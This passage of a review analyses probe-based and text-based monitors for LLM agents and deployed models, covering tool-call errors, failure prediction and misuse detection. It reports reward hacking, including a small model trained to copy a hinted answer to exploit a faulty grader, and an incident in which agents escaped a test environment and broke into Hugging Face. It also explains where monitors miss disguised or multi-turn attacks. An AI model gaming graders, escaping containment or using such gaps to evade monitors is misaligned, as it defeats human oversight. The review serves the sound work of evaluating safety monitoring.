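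The SAE was not useful. Aghzal and colleagues compared which features were active at layer 27 before invented actions and before valid ones, took the ten with the largest differences, and looked at the tokens each one promoted. Most had nothing to do with searching or choosing an action. They suspect this is because the SAE was trained on ordinary text. The result is narrow because it rests on one pretrained SAE at the last layer and one way of naming features. An SAE trained on agent trajectories might do better.

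### Why the agent does it

A probe and a vector can both work without identifying the cause of a failure. To look for the cause, Aghzal and colleagues disturbed one component at a time on steps where the model had chosen a valid action, either multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by ten or adding random noise to an attention head. Few components mattered much, and disturbing those that did produced errors unlike the model's natural ones. Amplifying layer 15 turned a valid selector into "VAR-1000000000…", whereas a typical natural failure reads "Search make, model, or keyword". Damaging a component until the output fails may therefore not reproduce the failure an engineer wants to explain.

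Changing several components at once worked little better. Earlier research on models that answer from retrieved documents had found that made-up answers often arise when feed-forward layers outweigh attention, which carries information from the prompt. Aghzal and colleagues tried about 40 combinations of stronger attention and altered feed-forward layers. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Changing the ten heads that had mattered most individually, along with three feed-forward layers, fixed 4.4% of invented actions.

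The gap between 8.9% and 85.4% makes sense because every component adds to the residual stream, so steering can shift the total without anybody knowing which components supplied it. This makes steering practical, but it also means that successful steering reveals little about the mechanism.

Activation patching is the usual tool for finding the mechanism, but it needs two runs with closely matched prompts. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts suit it because they line up word for word and differ only in the landmark, so any change in the answer must come from that difference. Two steps of a web agent seldom line up like this. A valid action and an invented one usually come from different sites, tasks and histories, and the 2,000th token may be a menu item in one prompt and part of an earlier action in the other. If copying an activation between them changes the output, the change is hard to attribute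 to any one of these differences.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs by taking a step with a valid action, deleting that action from the list and running the model again. The model invented an action in only 38% of these altered steps and picked something else from the list in the rest. The two runs in a pair also diverged quickly. One step later, they chose the same selector 28% of the time, and their pages had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.52 (the number of words on both pages divided by the number on either). These pairs are therefore usable only within a single step, and only for the minority of steps where the deletion leads the model to invent an action. Those steps may be unusual, since the agent found no acceptable substitute in the list.

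One variant of patching doesn't require a second prompt. The experimenter adds noise to part of a prompt, which damages the answer, and then restores the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Aghzal and colleagues did this for steps where the model had written "Search". When they corrupted the task description or the start of the selector, the model still gave "Search" a probability of about 0.68. When they corrupted the action list instead, the probability fell to 0.33.

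Restoring the residual stream at layer 27, the last layer, brought back 0.36, but this is less revealing because restoring the vector there comes close to restoring the answer directly. Restoring a single attention output brought back at most 0.075, and restoring a single feed-forward output at most 0.067.

An engineer who knows that the list matters still doesn't know what to change in it. In the landmark example, the engineer can infer the repair from the responsible word, but an action list has dozens of entries and any property of it might be responsible. The source of the agent's choice also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector value earlier, and corrupting the list made no difference because the model could copy the value from its history. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this situation in a thought experiment where either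 of two sources is enough, so damaging one has no visible effect.

### Whether a tool is needed, and how risky it is

An agent can also fail by answering from memory when it should look something up. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to catch this before the agent acts. They work at the bank Barclays and were thinking of agents that can place trades or send instructions to clients.

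In one study, researchers took multi-step conversations with tool calls from a dataset that Nvidia published and cut each one off just before a step. They ran the text up to the cut through two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and converted them into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at several layers. One linear probe on these features predicts whether the step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next call carries low, medium or high risk. The labels come from the next step in the dataset, so the probes learn what the reference answer required, which may differ from what the model is about to do.

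Tatsat and Shater also fitted probes to the raw activations. The table's rows for always giving the same answer are based on the class counts in the SAE probes' test data, but the raw probes had slightly different test sets.

| Accuracy on held-out steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: always "yes" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Tool needed: SAE probe | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed: raw probe | 81.8% | 81.0% |
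| Risk tier: always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Risk tier: SAE probe | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk tier: raw probe | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The risk probe has the higher accuracy but is the weaker result. Most calls are low-risk lookups, so the SAE probe beats always answering "low risk" by less than two percentage points. A risk monitor has to find the dangerous calls. For GPT-OSS, the probe found 49 of 69 and rated 17 of the 20 it missed as low risk. For Gemma, it found 61 of 89 and rated 21 of the 28 it missed as low risk.

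A table of tool names would be a stronger baseline for the probe. Tatsat and Shater assigned each tool to a risk tier using keywords, which put 920 tools in the low tier (searches and lookups), 27 in the medium tier (such as writing a file) and 21 in the high tier (such as deleting an account or running code). Because these labels are based on tool names, the table gives the tier without error once the model has written a call, before the harness executes it. The probe can beat the table only by predicting the tier earlier or by judging tools whose risk depends on their arguments, and these labels can't test the second ability.

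The test of the tool-need probe is fairer because a lookup table cannot determine whether a question needs fresh data. One baseline is the agent's own behaviour. When GPT-OSS replayed 760 held-out episodes, its choice of whether to call a tool matched the reference in 78.6% of steps, better than the SAE probe but worse than the raw probe.

Most of the model's mistakes were omissions. It made no call in 343 (34.2%) of the steps that needed one, and the SAE probe flagged about 258 (75%) of these. The probe's recall over all steps that needed a tool was about the same, at 74%, so it wasn't merely predicting what the model would do next. This is the most encouraging result in the paper. However, the probe also wrongly called for a tool in 23% of the steps that needed none. If that rate also holds for the roughly 860 steps where the model rightly answered without a tool, an operator would get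 about 200 false alarms along with the 258 correct ones.

Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes, without refitting, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool use. The tool-need probe agreed with the reference in 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, which they take as a sign that it transfers. But the error rates they report for the agents imply that about 88% of these steps needed a tool, so always answering "yes" would have been about as accurate as the GPT-OSS probe and more accurate than the Gemma probe.

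The risk probe transferred worse, at 46.6% and 43.7%. In one BFCL episode about share trading, it rated all five steps as high risk, including one that only looked up an order's details. A probe that rated every trading step as high risk would not help a bank tell risky steps from safe ones.

Raw probes were more accurate on the original data, so Tatsat and Shater instead defend the SAE version on the grounds that an auditor reviewing a blocked action can see which features triggered the block. This argument has some appeal for the risk probe, whose top features on Gemma have labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". But the tool-need probe's top labels include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which would give an auditor little idea why the agent should have called a tool.

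Tatsat and Shater also removed the ten strongest tool-need features for GPT-OSS from the probe's input, which reversed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed the prediction in 1 of 10. They point out that they left the model itself unchanged, so the test shows what the probe relies on, not what makes the agent call a tool.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict whether a tool is needed, then prefills the start of the model's reply based on that prediction and lets the model continue. The paper reports a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than either a plain prompt or a prompt that makes the model reason first. Because prefilling changes text instead of activations, an engineer can see exactly what the intervention did.

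### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

An agent that has decided to call a tool can still choose the wrong one or fill in the wrong values. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) looked for these errors in three open models. They built agents for everyday calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index, and counted a call as wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference. A small neural network then used the last layer's activations at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket to predict whether the call was wrong.

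For comparison, they sampled the model's answer three times and checked whether the function names and arguments agreed. This works without access to activations but requires extra runs of the model, while the classifier reuses the run that produced the call.

| Model | Calls that were wrong | Classifier: recall | Classifier: alarms that were right | Sampling: recall | Sampling: alarms that were right |
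|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24% | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B | 17% | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

Healy and colleagues claim that their classifier had higher recall than sampling on all three models, but the figures they compare (0.86 for GPT-OSS, for example) average over right and wrong tool calls. On wrong calls alone, sampling caught more of the errors for two of the three models. The classifier caught more for Qwen, but two in three of its alarms were false. Its accuracy on Qwen was 74%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 83%.

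The comparison has a flaw that could favour either method. For Llama and Qwen, the accuracies that Healy and colleagues give for sampling imply a smaller share of wrong calls than in the classifier's test data, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same cases. Sampling also suits calculations, which have one right answer. It would raise more false alarms where several different calls would be acceptable, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

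The largest study of this kind is more favourable to probes. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights on 750 BFCL examples each, and fitted linear probes to the activation at the last token of the call. They left out the models that were right 80% of the time or less, and most of the rest gave an AUC above 0.80 at most layers. The probes worked better on the 70-billion-weight models than on those with about 8 billion, by about 0.06 on average, and the signal was strongest in the middle to late layers. Healy and colleagues had read only the last layer, which may have reduced their accuracy.

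Many tool-call errors can be caught without a probe. A few lines of code can detect an invented tool name, a missing argument or text where a number should be, and some harnesses can prevent these errors by restricting what the model may write. Well-formed calls with a wrong value and unnecessary calls are harder to catch.

Yeats and colleagues tested whether probes trained on some kinds of tool-call errors could detect others. For instance, they trained probes on wrong values and missing arguments, then tested them on wrong types and invented names. Many of the AUCs stayed above 0.75, which suggests that the probes detect something that different kinds of wrong call have in common. Such probes could help catch errors that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

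A model that is right more than 80% of the time makes fewer than 150 errors in 750 examples, and only some of those, fewer than 45, end up in the test data. The examples also have short contexts and well-defined tools. Yeats and colleagues did not test long contexts or conversations with several turns, the conditions under which Lampinen and colleagues saw probe directions flip.

### Reward hacking

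Reward hacking means getting a task marked as done by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The output can look excellent, so checking its format doesn't catch the problem. In September 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software, announced probes to detect it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. It reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

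That range reflects a broad definition, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory after an instruction to work it out. Many people wouldn't call the copying cheating if the solution was right. This also makes the test data unlike most ordinary work, which affects how useful an alarm is. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and flags 5% of honest runs, 95% of its alarms are correct when half of the runs are hacks, but only 15% are correct when 1% of the runs are hacks.

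The researchers built the probes by writing simple code examples with and without cheating, averaging the activations for each set, and taking the difference. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One was about processors that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests. Another was about an AI that turned aerial photos into maps and hid information in the maps to cheat at turning them back into photos. Neither passage resembles the code that defined the direction, which is reasonable evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure. Engineers could run the same check on any probe they build.

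Goodfire also claims that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by a chain-of-thought monitor, a second language model that reads the agent's written reasoning. In its summary, Goodfire describes the detection as quite effective but gives no error rates. Any second monitor will catch some cases that the first one missed, if only because it raises more alarms. To judge whether the probes are worth installing, an operator needs to know how many extra hacks they catch at the same number of false alarms, and how that compares with spending the money on a better text monitor.

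The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment on a model with half a billion weights. The author trained the model to do arithmetic with a deliberately faulty grader, which accepted both the correct answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model did not learn to exploit this loophole on its own, so the author made the sums longer and printed that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time instead of calculating.

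A linear probe on the activations detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998. Comparing the answer with the hint detected it perfectly. Even a rule based on the size of the answer reached an AUC of 0.98, because adding everything up gives larger numbers. The probe did worst at the last token of the prompt, where an early warning would have been useful. Its AUC there was 0.565, barely better than guessing.

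The author then tried to provoke a hack that only a probe could catch, by requiring several lines of working before the answer. The model never learned to fake the working and became better at arithmetic instead. The experiment used one tiny model and single training runs, and the models that Goodfire studied do find subtler ways to cheat. It still shows why a near-perfect AUC for detecting reward hacking means little until someone has tried the obvious check on the output. Goodfire's agents reason about hidden tests or recall solutions, which can't be caught by matching a string, so they are a much better case for reading activations.

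### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper on the same web-agent study, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues divide agent failures by where they begin. A surface-level failure arises within one run of the model and is visible in its output, such as a malformed argument, a misremembered fact or an invalid command. In a trajectory-level failure, each output may be coherent, but the agent decides to do the wrong thing. The error can be a single bad decision that leads to a sensible-looking but impossible action, or it can build up over many steps, as when an agent drifts from its goal or sticks with a plan despite evidence against it.

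The position paper argues that current methods suit surface-level failures because three assumptions hold for them: a few components or input positions are responsible, comparable runs are available, and everything that matters happens inside the model. The web-agent study challenges the first two. The third fails because the same computation can succeed or fail depending on the website. For example, an agent may click the right link on a page that has changed since it loaded, and the model's activations won't explain the result.

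Aghzal and colleagues classify invented page elements as a trajectory-level failure, arguing that the model commits to a generic plan before it writes the action. The probe's AUC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt supports this, but it shows only that the prompt and the model's processing of it make an invented action more likely. By other criteria the failure looks surface-level, because code can detect it in the output and steering the activations at one token and one layer usually makes the action valid.

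The position paper predicts that intervening on the output can't repair a failure that began in the plan. The steering experiments don't settle this because they measured valid actions rather than completed tasks. The prediction would be doubtful if steered agents finished more tasks, but it would hold if they clicked links that were valid but didn't help with the task.

The other experiments fit the division between surface-level and trajectory-level failures unevenly. The malformed calls in the tool-selection studies are surface-level, and a schema check or repeated sampling often works as well as a probe or better. A skipped tool call is trajectory-level because the answer is coherent but based on a bad decision, yet a plain linear probe on raw activations could tell whether a tool was needed about 81% of the time. Reward hacking is also a decision, and Goodfire reports a clear signal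 for it. So the division doesn't predict which failures a probe can detect, though it does better at predicting which ones researchers can explain, since none of these studies traced a trajectory-level failure to its cause.

The position paper also argues that testing an agent's behaviour is not enough, because a rare failure may never occur during testing. It adds that somebody who knew how a model commits to a plan could watch for the commitment itself. This argument is reasonable for rare, serious failures. But a probe also needs examples of the failure, and the drop after the list format changed shows that a monitor can face conditions it wasn't tested on.

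Some trajectory-level failures show few early signs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors that predict, while an agent is working, whether it will fail the whole task. Reported AUCs for such monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94, but the researchers suspected that the monitors were mostly recognising hard tasks.

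They illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each attempt and scores each one by its task's observed failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and 1 wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs from the same task, which count half each. Its AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it can't tell a successful attempt at either task from a failed one.

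In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs of attempts compared different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only the difficulty of each task for each model reached an AUC of up to 0.945. When they compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, the monitors they tested, including probes on activations, had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. The signal grew later in the run and was stronger for weaker agents. In replays with a fixed token budget, stopping runs that were predicted to fail helped only when the AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Using the predictions to decide which tasks should get more attempts worked better.

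The same problem may affect the other probes. Splitting the data by episode stopped the web-agent probe from memorising a site, but the probe could still recognise the kind of page on which the model tends to invent things. That may be good enough for deciding whether to double-check the next step, but it would not show that the probe had detected an error by the agent on a particular attempt. Testing that would require repeated runs from the same page.

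Training data for trajectory-level monitors is also hard to label because a run that ends badly usually starts well. A monitor trained to flag every step of a failed run will learn to flag good steps. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which predicts failure from observable behaviour alone, addresses this by finding the first critical error that the agent never corrected and treating the steps before it as sound.

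*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses probes for that labelling task. It runs finished transcripts through a language model and fits a probe at every layer to find the step that caused each failure. Each transcript has exactly one such step, so in a run of 50 steps, a probe that never flagged anything would label 49 correctly. The method therefore gives the failing steps extra weight in training.

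## Monitors running on live traffic

The experiments on agents mostly covered a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and the researchers had some way to tell which steps were bad. A company that serves a model to the public handles far more text, nearly all of it harmless and none of it labelled. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. People can read only a small fraction of that, so an automatic check has to go through it first, and the check's cost per conversation matters about as much as its accuracy.

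Probes are well suited to monitoring live traffic because the service already computes the activations while it answers, so the only extra work is running a very small classifier on them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model read everything instead could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first.

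Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Japanese technology group Rakuten use probes on real traffic or on their own training runs. Nearly all the published figures come from the companies that built or bought the monitors, and they can measure some of these quantities much better than others.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose this subject partly because such requests are hard to identify. A request to find weak points in code can come from an attacker or a defender, and both look a lot like ordinary programming. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attack prompts, along with harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

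The probes learned from short prompts, with attacks under 10,000 tokens. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and the difference broke the standard design. To judge a whole prompt, a plain linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n + b

Suppose that 20 tokens of a prompt ask for an attack and score 5 each, that every other token scores −1, and that the probe flags any prompt with an average score above 0 (with b = 0). In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average falls to (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, and the probe misses the attack.

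Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves that problem, but longer harmless prompts have more chances to contain a token that happens to score high. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues slide a ten-token window along the prompt, average the scores inside each window and keep the highest average. In the example, a window inside the attack averages 5 however long the prompt is. A window containing one stray harmless token that scores 8 and nine neighbours at −1 averages (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1 and causes no alarm. In the real probe, a small neural network first transforms the activations, and the probe learns how much weight to give each token in a window.

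To test the designs on long inputs, the researchers took coding prompts from real users, removed personal information and padded the prompts with code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a short harmful request before the code, after it or just ahead of the last repository.

The table also covers multi-turn attacks, in which the malicious aim emerges only over several messages, and disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a short attack prompt as a story. The weighted error combines all the tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

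| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Probe that adds up the highest token scores | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.52% | 38.14% |
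| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Ten-token window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The plain linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks but only about 14% of the short ones. Tests on prompts like its training data would not have revealed this failure. The attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had used as a strong baseline against SAEs, missed 88% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts as well fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations from million-token prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory. The window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

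Probe design mattered much more than luck in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on a validation set. For the median design, this lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical version. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

No design did best in every case, so the choice depends on which mistakes the operator most wants to avoid. The moving-average probe caught far more of the multi-turn and disguised attacks than the window probe, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. That would make it too disruptive for people who work in security.

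Kramár and colleagues' main results support their claim that their best probes are comparable to language models. They also claim in one place that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but prompted Flash had a lower weighted error than any probe, and the uncertainty ranges are wide. They chose the window probe after seeing the test results, so its reported performance is probably slightly too good.

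The most worrying result is that the window probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a defence. The long attacks are simpler than many real cases, because each one contains a short, explicit request surrounded by unrelated code. A long agent session can build up to something harmful without any single passage that reveals it. The multi-turn attacks come closest to that, and the window probe missed 26% of them.

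Google has since put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, drawing on these findings. All the figures above come from test sets, though. The harmless prompts include real traffic from a different Google service than the one in the training data, so the false-alarm rates are fairly believable. Experts selected some of the attacks and the researchers constructed the others, but real attackers may write different ones.

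### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier check

The probe and the prompted model make different mistakes, so Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. If the score is between the two, Flash classifies the prompt.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything also had a lower error than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error, presumably because Flash's answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

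In January 2026, Anthropic published a similar system called Constitutional Classifiers++. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest on LessWrong, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage of several classifiers. The system uses a fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges a request and its answer together. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%.

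In a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, so the second stage clears roughly 99 of every 100 cases that reach it. The refusal rate is among the most reliable figures any company has published on these monitors, because Anthropic can count refusals on live traffic. It doesn't show how many of the 500 refusals were warranted, or how many harmful exchanges got through.

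Few alarms turn out to be correct because harm is rare. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, one in a thousand of them harmful, and its probe has a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%. The probe catches 930 of the 1,000 harmful sessions, but it also flags 54,945 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 930 of the 55,875 flags, or about 1.7%, are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need more than 4,600 hours to check them all.

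The calculation has a shorter form that makes it easier to see what another check would add:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a session is bad × (recall / false-positive rate)

The odds that a flag from the probe is right are (1/999) × (0.93/0.055) ≈ 0.017, or one right flag for every 59 wrong ones. Running a second check on the flagged sessions multiplies the odds again. If it catches 95% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it multiplies the odds by 95, to about 1.6 to 1. That leaves about 884 right flags and 549 wrong ones, so 62% of the flags are right and the review takes about 120 hours. Overall recall falls from 93% to about 88%, because the second check misses some bad sessions and can't recover the 70 that the probe missed.

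An operator would therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms, since each one only leads to a second check. If the probe blocked users directly, the same threshold would turn away about 55,000 harmless sessions.

The multiplication is valid only if the second check errs as rarely on escalated sessions as on ordinary ones. It probably errs more often on escalated sessions, because the harmless sessions that a probe wrongly flags tend to confuse other classifiers too. In the Gemini tests, Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. If the second check wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless sessions that reached it, about 7,700 false alarms would remain and only about one flag in ten would be correct. An operator who measures the second check on random traffic will therefore expect far fewer false alarms than the reviewers get.

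OpenAI has added another layer to its system for monitoring its own models, according to Business Today's October 2026 news report *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first look for suspicious patterns in the activations. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool calls, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. The system covers OpenAI's evaluations, its employees' use of the coding agent Codex, and all frontier runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

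OpenAI tested the system by replaying recorded activity from a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a network configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

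The September case is better evidence than the replay because the alarm came while the run was still going, whereas the replay tested OpenAI's safeguards on an incident it already knew about. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, since a reviewer model reading the tool calls might have noticed an escape without them. Outsiders could also judge the system better if they knew how many false alarms responders handled in the same period, because too many could keep responders from acting so quickly.

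### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

A false alarm matters less when the response to it is mild. Rakuten wanted to remove personal data, such as names and addresses, from users' messages to its AI agents before processing them further. A false alarm there removes only a harmless word or two, while a miss can send a customer's address to another company's model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the monitor the two companies built and presents it as the first known use of SAEs in a company's guardrails.

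The monitor uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model that runs as a sidecar, rather than from the model that answers the user. The software cuts each message into pieces of up to 128 tokens, runs them through Llama and collects every token's activation at layer 12. An SAE turns each activation into a sparse list of 32,768 features. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these.

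The sidecar lets a company use this kind of monitor even if it rents its main model from a provider that shares no activations. But the monitor is a text classifier that uses the sidecar's activations as input, so it can't detect anything about the main model's own plans or errors. Cutting the text into short pieces helps it avoid the long-prompt problem that made the first Gemini probes fail.

Goodfire could not train on real customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it used English and Japanese examples written by a language model. The companies then tested the probes on production data from Rakuten. The SAE probes generalized better from synthetic to real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes.

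This contradicts most of the comparisons from early 2025, and it surprised Goodfire. The company suggests several possible reasons, including a larger shift between training and use, an SAE with a smaller dictionary, the need to label individual tokens instead of whole texts, and the large amount of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. Goodfire's own tests give some support to the last explanation, since the SAE probes lost their advantage when the text was only in English. Two Goodfire employees, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, discussed the project in the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. The episode's summary lists personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations, so Rakuten's result doesn't always hold even for this kind of task.

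The SAE probes compared less favorably with a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire trained to label the same data. The probes matched it when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens but did worse when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues that once the sidecar is running, a company can add another category with little training and almost no extra computation, and without affecting the existing probes. A company with a fine-tuned classifier would have to retrain it or run a second one. This argument is stronger for a company with dozens of rules to enforce than for one that only wants to find addresses.

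Goodfire puts more emphasis on a different result. When it simply asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, the model scored 51%, while the SAE probe on the same model scored 96%. These are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the prompted model had only its instructions, so the gap partly reflects the value of training. F1 also weights missed personal data and false alarms equally, which Rakuten doesn't. A monitor with perfect precision and 92.3% recall has an F1 of 96% but misses one item of personal data in 13. A monitor with perfect recall and 92.3% precision has the same F1 and misses none.

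Larger models did well when Goodfire prompted them, but they cost more. The probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably. Much of that saving comes from using a small model, so the fine-tuned DeBERTa would have been cheap too. The test on production messages is still stronger evidence than most companies offer, and Goodfire reported a baseline that equalled or beat its own product even though it sells this kind of monitor.

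### Monitors that read only the text

Anthropic also runs a monitor that doesn't need activations. Business Today describes a system called self-assessment, in which Claude evaluates a conversation's safety immediately after answering. Claude writes a short note, hidden from the user, that can include why it flagged the conversation, the type of harm, its urgency and whether Claude refused the request. Anthropic has used the system on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026. The system only marks conversations for later review, and other safeguards do the blocking.

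The design resembles one that Tillman and Mossing had described, in which an operator adds a short question after text the model has already processed. Anthropic reports that on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so true recall could be higher or lower. Suppose a service has 1,000 harmful conversations and the expensive classifier finds 800 of them. Self-assessment finds 624 of those 800 and an unknown number of the other 200. Its true recall is then between 62%, if it misses all 200, and 82%, if it catches them all. The expensive classifier will also have flagged some harmless conversations by mistake, which adds further uncertainty.

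Measuring recall directly on live traffic is difficult because it requires labeling a random sample of conversations, including those that no monitor flagged. If one in a thousand conversations is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful ones, too few for a precise estimate. Companies therefore measure recall on test sets, as Google did, or against another classifier, as Anthropic did here. False-positive rates are easier to measure because harmless traffic is plentiful.

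Anthropic's figures still show how much a low false-positive rate helps. In the example of a million sessions with 1,000 bad ones, a monitor with 78% recall and 1% false positives catches 780 and wrongly flags 9,990. About 7.2% of its flags are right, compared with 1.7% for the hypothetical probe, but it misses 220 bad sessions while the probe misses 70. Whether the monitor or the probe is better depends on whether a second check follows. Self-assessment has another weakness, since a user who has tricked Claude into helping may also have tricked it into judging the conversation harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when people deliberately try to get around it.

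The data company Snowflake has published the results of a human review of sessions flagged by its misuse detector. The detector reads the full record of an agent's session, including messages, tool calls and results, and looks for misuse by the person directing the agent. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from Snowflake's internal data. They confirmed misuse in 21, classed 2 as candidates, set 26 aside for more context and judged the other 561 to be authorised engineering and security work.

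Reviewers confirmed about 3.4% of the 610 flagged sessions. If every candidate and unresolved case turned out to be real, the share would rise to 8%. Snowflake cautions that this is not the detector's accuracy in production, since the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The numbers also don't measure how much misuse the detector missed, because the review covered only flagged sessions. They match the base-rate calculation, in which even a decent monitor produces mostly wrong flags.

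Most of the false alarms came from work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context, such as who had set the goal and whether they had permission. Gao's proof shows that an activation can't contain information that is missing from the text, so if the authorisation is recorded in a separate system, no probe on the agent can find it, and the monitor needs access to those records.

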